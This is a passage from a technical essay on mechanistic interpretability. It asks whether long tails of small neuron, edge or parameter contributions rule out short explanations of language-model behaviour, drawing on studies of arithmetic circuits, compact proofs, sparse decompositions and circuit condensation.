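Allowing more error never increases $L(e)$. A behaviour has a short explanation if $L(e)$ is small at an error the reader can accept.

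### How long a list has to be

The simplest description lists components from the largest effect down and stops when the rest no longer matter. Suppose that effects add up, that they all have the same sign, and that the component in $j$th place has an effect proportional to $j^{-a}$. If the supply of components is unlimited and $a$ is above 1, a list of the top $k$ leaves out the share

$$e = \frac{\sum_{j>k} j^{-a}}{\sum_{j\ge 1} j^{-a}} \approx \frac{k^{-(a-1)}}{(a-1)\,\zeta(a)},$$

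where $\zeta(a)$ is the full sum $1 + 2^{-a} + 3^{-a} + \dots$ and the approximation replaces the sum in the numerator with an integral. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k \approx \left[\frac{1}{(a-1)\,\zeta(a)\,e}\right]^{1/(a-1)}.$$

The length of the list therefore grows as $e^{-1/(a-1)}$, which is very sensitive to $a$.

| Exponent $a$ | Components for 10% error | Components for 1% error | Halving the error multiplies the list by |
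|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 60 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 5,900 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 57,000 | 6 billion | 32 |

A real network may have fewer components than the number given in the table. With a million components and $a = 1.2$, an explanation has to list about 460,000 of them to reduce its error to 1%.

If $a$ is 1 or less, the sum has no limit, so the length of the list depends on the size of the network. At $a = 1$, a network with $N$ components needs roughly $N^{1-e}$ of them. For a 10% error, that is about 470 out of 1,000 or 237,000 out of a million. Below 1, the list is a fixed fraction of the network, $(1-e)^{1/(1-a)}$, which for $a = 0.5$ and a 10% error is 81%. The earlier 1,000-component example has a completely flat tail, and a list would need 801 components for a 10% error and 981 for a 1% error. (This $a$ describes effects by rank. The exponent $\alpha$ of the matching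 histogram is $1 + 1/a$, so an $\alpha$ of 2 or more means that the list grows with the network.)

Real effects needn't follow one power law over their whole range. Scaling up Turner and colleagues' sample gives a list of helpful weights that grows from 8 million to 45 million, or 5.6 times, when the error falls from 10% to 1%. A power law with an exponent of about 2.3 would give the same growth, but it would need only three weights for a 10% error. The effects must therefore fall slowly over the first few million ranks and much faster later. Reporting the length of the list at two or three error levels avoids this problem, since the counts don't depend on the shape of the curve.

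### Long lists with short descriptions

A description can be much shorter than the list it stands for. Suppose each of 1,000 components raises the logit of the right name by 0.0005 on every prompt. That sentence describes all their effects. Suppose instead that each component raises the logit of one particular word after another particular word, and that the pairs have nothing in common. With a vocabulary of 4,096 words, each pair takes 24 bits to write down. All 1,000 take 24,000 bits, or about 15,500 if the order doesn't matter. The two sets could have the same average scores and cumulative curve.

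The standard measure of this difference is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. Because there are so few short programs, very few collections of 1,000 unrelated pairs have a program much shorter than the list itself. Fewer than one such collection in 1,000 has a program that saves more than ten further bits.

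*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) mentions a real case in which many contributions follow one rule. Some small transformers learn to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Yip and colleagues (2024) found that the MLP in these networks performs numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many thin slices. If each neuron supplies a slice, a researcher who scores the neurons one at a time will find a long list of small contributions, although one formula covers them all.

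A list can even take more bits to write down than the network. Just stating which 8 million of the 331 million weights in Turner and colleagues' model supply 90% of the positive helpfulness takes about 55 million bits. The original model's 2.9 million parameters take about 46 million bits at 16 bits each, and they reproduce its behaviour exactly. The parameters wouldn't count as an explanation, but their length sets an upper limit on $L(e)$, and this list exceeds it.

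There is no matching way to establish a lower limit. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that, beyond a certain length, no one can prove that an object lacks a shorter description. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one showing that some object has no description shorter than a million bits, and then print that object. The program would be perhaps a few thousand bits long, and it would itself be a description of the object. So if the proofs are sound, the search can never succeed.

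Researchers can thus prove that a behaviour has a short explanation by producing one, but they can't in general prove that it has none. They can prove something weaker, for example that no list of fewer than 801 components reaches a 10% error in the 1,000-component network. (With a finite set of prompts and a limit on running time, trying every short program would also settle the matter in principle, but there are far too many to try.)

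### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

Arithmetic is a well-known example of a behaviour that may consist of many unrelated rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". They patched each attention head and MLP layer with its value on another randomly chosen problem. In Llama3-8B, a few heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. A circuit of these heads and all the MLPs had an average faithfulness of 0.96. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20.

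They then patched single neurons. For each operation, they kept the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer. Faithfulness stayed high when they replaced the other neurons in those layers with their averages.

Many of these 3,200 neurons respond to a pattern that a person can recognize. One is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. No single pattern gives the answer, but a few together can narrow it down. For 226 − 68, an answer between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 can only be 158. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a bag of heuristics.

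An automatic procedure matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule. To test these matches, the researchers set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other prompts. The researchers attribute the remaining accuracy partly to the other rules that apply to each prompt. Removing neurons from several rules that apply to a prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that don't.

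These neurons are better described as a very long list of leading components than as a tail in the sense used here. Nikankin and colleagues selected them because they had the largest individual effects, and the circuit worked with the other 98.5% of the neurons in those layers held at their averages. The study also provides little evidence about whether a tail exists, because its faithfulness measure divides the right answer's logit by the largest logit. Once the right answer ranks first, this ratio is 1 however far ahead it is, so a tail that doubled the right answer's lead would not change the score.

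It is also unclear how unrelated the rules are. The classification allows only 83 remainder rules for any one number (11 divisors, each with its possible remainders), so thousands of neurons could share a fairly small set of rules. But the labels alone wouldn't reproduce the model's answers. A neuron gets a label if its strongest prompts overlap with the rule's prompts by at least 60%, so it may fail on many prompts that the rule covers. The strength of each neuron's contribution also matters. Wrong answers had more applicable neurons than right ones on average, but those neurons together gave the correct number slightly less support.

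Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a much more unified account of addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Nikankin and colleagues also studied the first two. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On their account, a model adds two numbers by combining their positions on each circle, much as one adds hours by turning a clock hand. In GPT-J, a nine-term helix for the sum often preserved the information needed for the answer better than 27 general-purpose dimensions did.

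Many of the heuristic neurons could be parts of this one mechanism. A neuron that follows the circle of period 10 would look like a rule about the last digit, and one that follows the circle of period 100 could look like a rule about a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the idea on the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. When they replaced the rest with averages, the model could still complete 80% of the prompts. They fitted each neuron's input with a formula based on the helix and put the fitted values back into the model, which gave about 75% of the performance of the real values.

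The formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, about 124,000 in all, while the test covers only 10,000 sums. The method can therefore be stated briefly, but describing what each neuron does takes far more detail. The researchers also couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they accept that the clock method may be only one of several in use.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier studies into algorithmic and heuristic camps. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) builds on the heuristic account. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a finding by Baeumel and colleagues that models use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when they read a three-digit number as a single token.

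The example also shows that an explanation's length depends on what it has to predict. Llama3.1-8B gets 98% of these sums right, so "it adds the two numbers" correctly predicts all but 2% of its answers. The explanation becomes long only if it also has to predict which sums the model gets wrong, or what happens when someone removes a neuron.

### What it takes to bound the unexplained part

An explanation that leaves out small terms can still come with a guarantee about how much they matter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the one below it, and copy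 whatever they attend to. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy exactly, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. With a good explanation, a proof can skip most of this work. But for every part the explanation doesn't cover, the proof has to assume the values that would hurt performance most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

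| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat groups of small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the direct path from input to output | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the approximation error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The direct path in the last two rows has almost no effect on the models' accuracy, but when the researchers used a crude bound on its error, they lost nearly all of the guarantee.

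The same problem appears in the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. One simple pattern, a preference for larger numbers, accounts for nearly all of the result. In the paper's main model, what remains after removing the main patterns from each matrix could change the difference between two scores in the same row by up to 1.85, while the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7. Multiplying out the matrices gives the 1.85 figure, but a shorter proof has to avoid that multiplication.

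| Method | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out the four leftover matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Follow the worst case through one matrix after another | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 |

The bound in the second row is so much larger because it assumes that each matrix stretches most in exactly the direction of the previous matrix's largest output. In matrices that look like noise, these directions rarely line up. But a proof can use this fact only if it justifies it, and the only justification anyone had was the result of the full multiplication. A more careful method that multiplied out part of the product lowered the bound to 5.7. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up. If so, a complete explanation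 would be long even for a network in which the small terms cancel.

The same thing happens from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the bound

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta_l,$$

where $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, $\eta_l$ is the new error that the layer adds, and $K_l$ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If every layer adds 0.01 and can double a difference, the bound after ten layers is 10.2. If the errors were unrelated and no layer stretched them, their typical total would be about 0.03.

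That work tries to produce such proofs automatically, using a crosscoder, a network that describes the activity of many layers with one set of features. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron, and some of that error is avoidable. In ordinary crosscoders, the largest feature supplies about 30% of a neuron's total input on average. Training with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 80% and increased reconstruction error by only 20%.

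Only some of the looseness comes from the proofs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded the difference between GPT-2's layers and the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them, for inputs close to a given sentence. Both the proven upper limit and the largest differences they found by searching for bad inputs grew in later layers. They had to treat each layer separately because current methods can't handle the whole model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which finds circuits with provable guarantees, has the same limitation.

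Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. If each of 990 components changes the logit difference by at most 0.0005, the worst-case total is 0.495. If the signs of their effects are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.016. But in the 1,000-component example with a real tail, all 990 effects are positive, so the true total equals the worst case. An estimate that assumes unrelated signs would miss almost the whole tail, so anyone using such an estimate would first need to measure the tail's total effect.

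### Does a real tail rule out a short explanation?

The argument that it does needs four premises:

1. The tail is real, and leaving it out causes a larger error than the reader can accept.
2. No other way of dividing the network concentrates the tail's effect in a few components.
3. No short rule generates the small effects.
4. An explanation must reproduce the behaviour to within the acceptable error.

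If all four hold, any adequate explanation has to be long. The statistical tests and joint ablations described earlier can support only the claim about the tail's size. Whether another basis would concentrate the effect is a separate empirical question. Chaitin's result means that researchers can at best report that they looked for a short rule and didn't find one, so even a perfectly measured tail doesn't prove that a short explanation is impossible. Many serious but failed attempts to find a rule would strengthen the case that none exists, just as failed attempts to compress a file are evidence that it has little structure.

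How closely an explanation must reproduce the behaviour is partly a choice. It may cover only the main mechanism and state how much it leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs partly because they measure accuracy and simplicity together. For the largest-of-four models, the explanation lets a proof guarantee 95.3% accuracy with about four million times fewer operations than running every input. This is useful, although it leaves nearly five percentage points unaccounted for. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be better in models that followed the main pattern more closely, so understanding the main mechanism helps even when nobody can explain the rest.

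For the 1,000-component network with a real tail, such an explanation could describe the ten leading components and state that they produce only about half of the effect. That may be enough for someone who wants to know how those ten work.

An explanation also has to report its error in a way that suits its use. The average error can be small even when the errors on a few prompts are large. Those large errors hardly matter for predicting typical outputs, but they may be all that matters for finding rare harmful ones.

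## Whether a tail survives a change of parts or further training

Even if a researcher finds hundreds of small contributions to a behaviour in one basis, the same behaviour may depend on a single component in another.

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and a signal of strength $s$ raises the activity of each by $0.1s$. A later part of the network multiplies each activity by 0.1 and adds up the results, so the signal changes the logit difference by

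$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1s = s.$$

If $s$ is 1, ablating any one neuron lowers the logit difference by 0.01. The neuron scores form a flat tail with a participation ratio of 100. But the signal always moves the neurons together, along the direction $u = (0.1, 0.1, \dots, 0.1)$, which has length 1. If the researcher rotates the axes so that one points along $u$ and the other 99 are perpendicular to it, the component along $u$ scores 1 and the others score zero, although the network hasn't changed.

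The right basis also makes the effect easier to detect. If each neuron's activity varies independently from prompt to prompt, the score along $u$ is ten times as many standard errors above zero as a single neuron's score. A behaviour that depends on one neuron would be harder to detect in a randomly rotated basis, where it would look like about 100 contributions averaging 0.01.

Finding a single direction can tell us little, though, because whenever the output is a weighted sum of activities, the weights define a direction that carries the whole effect. The logit difference is almost a weighted sum of the entries in the model's final running sum, so one direction there accounts for nearly all of the name task without explaining how the model does it. The direction becomes useful when the researcher can also say what the earlier layers add along it.

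The total length of a description in a new basis includes the description of the basis itself. "All neurons equally" is short, but with 100 neurons, an arbitrary direction takes 100 numbers, as many as the list of neuron scores it replaces. Such directions save space only if they are reused across behaviours. If 200 behaviours share 20 directions, the directions take 2,000 numbers, and recording which one each behaviour uses takes another 200. Separate lists of neuron scores would take 20,000.

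### Modular addition

In modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, a much better basis costs almost nothing to describe. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. Its one MLP layer has 512 neurons, but the calculation is simplest in terms of waves. The network represents an input $a$ by $\cos(\omega_k a)$ and $\sin(\omega_k a)$ at a few frequencies $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$. It combines the two inputs using the identity

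$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b),$$

with a similar one for the sine, and gives each possible answer $c$ a logit that is roughly a weighted sum of the terms $\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$.

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. A single frequency barely favours that answer, because two wrong answers always score 0.998. But a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores much lower at another, so a few frequencies together identify the right answer. The network mainly used five frequencies. One formula generates all the possible waves, so a researcher only has to specify the frequencies and their strengths.

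This example is the classic reason to hope that a tail will disappear in a better basis. The case is unusually favourable, because the task is periodic and mathematicians had been using this basis for two centuries. Nobody has a formula for the right basis for predicting English text, so researchers have to learn one from data.

### What learned decompositions leave over

The features of a sparse autoencoder don't fully capture a layer's activity. The error term that holds the rest has as many dimensions as the activity and may contain many small contributions, but researchers who include it in a circuit as one node count them all as a single component. Marks and colleagues' feature circuits performed much worse without some of their error terms, so their lists of features may be short partly because those terms contain a tail. Researchers can check this by ablating the error terms alone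 and reporting the effect.

The errors can make a model perform much worse. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites a test that replaced one layer's activity in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then did only as well as it had after 10% of its training compute. The number of features also depends partly on the autoencoder size that researchers choose, because larger autoencoders tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones.

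Braun and colleagues divide the network's weights, rather than its activity, into parts. They write each weight matrix as a sum of these parts, each the product of two vectors, plus a small remainder. A second network estimates how important each part is at each position in the text, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down while requiring the model's output to stay about the same when any combination of unimportant parts is weakened or removed.

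They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition uses 9,972 parts, of which an average of 205 are active at each position. The next table gives the loss when they keep different parts and discard the rest, and the share of the original training compute at which the model had first reached that loss.

| Parts kept | Loss (nats) | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
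| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each part at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing all parts with an importance of zero raises the loss by 0.23 nats. That is 3% of the model's 8.1-nat improvement over giving every token the same probability, but it cancels the benefit of 88% of the training compute. Whether these parts look negligible therefore depends on the measure.

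The results with random strengths suggest that the discarded parts contribute something. Random strengths leave a part with an importance of zero at half strength on average, and they raise the loss by 0.12 nats compared with keeping every part. Removing such parts completely raises it by 0.22 nats, about twice as much. Many small contributions that add up would produce this pattern, although the randomness itself could also raise the loss.

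Braun and colleagues also searched for the combination of weakened parts that does the most harm. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of this search and 25 nats after 160. Weakening parts can therefore be very harmful in the worst combinations even if it is harmless in typical ones. They argue that complete robustness to such a search isn't necessarily desirable.

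The 205 active parts describe one position briefly, but only for a reader who already has the full set of parts. Each part takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to write down, depending on its matrix, so all 9,972 take between 15 and 38 million. The original model has about 28 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables. The decomposition therefore isn't clearly shorter than the weights, though it may be easier to understand.

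Some evidence suggests that these parts are less arbitrary than autoencoder features. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many parts, the number in use stayed about the same. Most of the parts that control attention also have weight in every head of their layer. If those heads work together, scoring them separately would split one mechanism into several smaller contributions.

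A learned replacement can also reproduce a network's outputs by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many algorithms give the same result. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the problem in a toy model with a known mechanism, where transcoders that can each write to several layers turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step connections. A replacement could therefore have a long list of separate contributions where the original had a short chain.

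### Training a network to use fewer parts

Researchers can also train the network itself to use fewer parts, instead of looking for a better basis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Their sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000.

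The researchers tested these models on 20 simple choices between two ways to continue a program, such as closing a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss when every other node was held at its average. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model with a similar loss on its training data. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Removing the circuits from the intact models severely damaged performance on the tasks.

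*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But at a fixed size, sparser models predict text less well, and Gao and colleagues consider them extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the best models. The comparison of templates also didn't clearly show that sparser weights lead a model to use one circuit for different wordings of a task.

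*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but found evidence that the small circuits in a sparse model don't reflect the model's true computations. This can happen because the search method rewards any small set of nodes that gets the task right, even if the intact model does the task differently.

At least one circuit has been used to predict something new about an intact model. The circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues expected longer lists to dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Both the intact model and ordinary models of similar ability made these mistakes. A successful prediction like this is better evidence for the circuit than its accuracy on the task used to find it.

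*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) starts from an ordinary trained model and concentrates one behaviour at a time into fewer edges. Each round ranks the edges, cuts up to 30% of the weakest, and trains an adapter (a small set of added weights) to reproduce the original model's output through the remaining edges. A cut edge carries the value it would have on a counterfactual prompt. The procedure undoes the round if task accuracy falls more than five percentage points below the full model's, or if perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rises more than 5% on other text.

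The experiment covered four tasks in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The condensed circuits were smaller than the best circuits from the unchanged models in 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without training gave circuits 7.4 times as large as the condensed ones, so a better search can't explain most of the reduction.

| Task | Unchanged model's circuit, relative to condensed | Accuracy before removal | Condensed circuit removed | Same number of random edges removed |
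|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 17.7 times | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 5.1 times | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Repeated sequences | 18.2 times | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Python documentation | 2.7 times | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

After condensation, GPT-2 small needed 58 edges between 24 heads and other parts for the name task, compared with 256 edges and 61 heads for an equally accurate circuit in the unchanged model. Circuit sizes range from 3 edges for two tasks in Gemma-3-1B to 1,877 for the documentation task in Qwen3-0.6B.

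Condensation also changed how much single edges mattered. In the typical circuit from an unchanged model, removing any one edge lowered accuracy by less than five points. In the median condensed circuit with at most eight edges, removing any one edge lowered accuracy by at least five points. Senthil Kumar could test every subset of edges in 19 circuits, and in 11 of those circuits no smaller subset was accurate enough.

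### Was the removed tail doing anything?

If training can remove a tail while the model still performs the task, the task didn't require that tail. In the 1,000-component example, training might double the effects of the ten leading components and reduce the other 990 to zero. The total would be 1.0, almost the same as the original 0.995, and the ten components would give anyone who plans to use the retrained model a short, complete explanation.

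But the 990 components contributed 0.495 before the retraining. The short explanation describes a different network that gives nearly the same answers. Someone who wants to know how the original model works, or what would happen if they disabled ten of its components, still needs to account for the tail, even though the retrained network doesn't have one.

Senthil Kumar's results give some support to both sides. His condensed circuits seem to build on routes the original models already used. In the median case, 100% of a condensed circuit's edges were also in the original model's circuit, compared with 8% for random edges. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original models on 96.5% of prompts.

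Other tests suggest that condensation left out something the original models were using. In Wang and colleagues' account of the name task, one group of heads steers attention away from the repeated name. Senthil Kumar changed the signal from these heads and checked whether the answer changed as the account predicts. It did 93% of the time in the condensed circuit, but only 64.5% of the time in the unmodified GPT-2. The account fits the condensed circuit better than it fits GPT-2, the model it was written about, probably because other parts of GPT-2 also influence the answer. Differences in circuit size may explain some of this gap.

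He also tested whether a circuit could predict the original model's mistakes from how strongly the circuit favoured its answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the condensed circuit for subject-verb agreement in Gemma-3-4B scored 0.82 with 180 edges. The best 180 edges from the unchanged model scored 0.68, but 2,000 of its edges scored 0.98. Condensation therefore improved prediction when few edges were used, but the longer list contained more information about the original model's behaviour.

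The condensed circuit's size also doesn't reflect everything the retraining added or changed. For the name task in GPT-2, the adapter has 2.36 million weights, far more numbers than it takes to list the 198 edges it removes from the circuit. The median model's perplexity on unfamiliar text rose by 9%, so the retraining affected more than the chosen task.

A tail that survives condensation may not be needed either. Pruning stopped because it was damaging the model's other abilities, while accuracy on the documentation task was still perfect. Many of the 1,877 remaining edges may therefore be unnecessary for the task.

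### When a small circuit is enough but the model works differently

A search can find a small working circuit even in a network that hasn't been retrained. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for several different circuits for the name task in GPT-2 by penalizing edges that earlier searches had used. They set every edge outside a circuit to zero. Two of their circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the right name on every prompt but shared only 96 edges, about twice as many as expected by chance. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

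Three of those 11 edges give 86.7% accuracy on their own. They form a path from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

Wang and colleagues found that this head lowers the right name's logit in the intact model, so we can't conclude that GPT-2 completes these sentences with three edges. The head probably succeeds in isolation because the circuit cuts off the inputs that determine where it attends, so it attends equally to all the preceding words. If it then lowers each name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs, the repeated name's logit falls twice as much as that of the right name, which occurs only once, and the right name ends up with the higher logit. Lowering the names' logits would then help in the three-edge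 circuit, though it hurts in the full model.

The drop in accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6% is harder to explain. Once the head's direct edge to the output is gone, the head can affect the answer only through a few later parts of the network, so cutting the edge that supplies it with information should have had little effect. Whatever the cause, these tests record only which name is ahead, so they provide little evidence about whether a tail adds to the logit difference.

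The three edges also seemed more necessary when Chen and colleagues pooled both orders of the two names. Removing all three from the circuits they had already found lowered the average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded the three edges found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. When they searched on each order separately, they found sparse circuits that worked well without any of the three edges.

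They conclude that many partly redundant mechanisms perform the task and are all active in normal use. Finding many working circuits is weak evidence for this because, by their own mathematical argument, a large network has so many subsets of edges that some very different ones will produce nearly the same output. A search for circuits that give the right answer can find such subsets even if the full model never relies on them separately.

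Requiring a closer match to the full model reduces this freedom. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits for the name task had an overlap of 0.06 when the search rewarded only the right answer, and 0.34 when circuits had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every possible next word.

A small circuit's high accuracy in isolation shows only that a small set of components is enough to do the task. To show that the full model works this way, researchers need to test the circuit inside it. They can check whether the circuit's components have the same values there as in isolation, and whether changing those values changes the full model's output by the predicted amount. They also need to measure what the remaining components add while the circuit is working.

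### When to call a tail irreducible

A claim that a tail can't be shortened needs to state which bases it covers and how much error it allows. For a class of bases $\mathcal{B}$ and an error $e$, the relevant length is

$$L_{\mathcal{B}}(e) = \min_{B \in \mathcal{B},\, d}\{\text{length}(B) + \text{length}(d) : \text{error}(B, d) \le e\},$$

where $d$ is a description written in basis $B$. The tail is irreducible relative to $\mathcal{B}$ and $e$ if this length isn't much shorter than the original list. In the 100-neuron example, a list of neurons needs 90 entries for a 10% error, so the tail is irreducible if the class contains only the neuron basis. It is reducible if the class includes rotations, because one easily described direction is then enough.

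The class should contain only ways of dividing the same network. Retraining produces a different network, so a condensed circuit can't show that the original's tail was reducible. The class also shouldn't allow a new basis for every prompt unless the length includes every basis. Otherwise, a researcher could choose whichever direction gives the right output for each prompt.

Even within a single basis, a removal experiment gives only an upper limit on the tail's length. Turner and colleagues tried only one order of removal, and another order might reach the same loss with far fewer than the 99 million virtual weights they kept.
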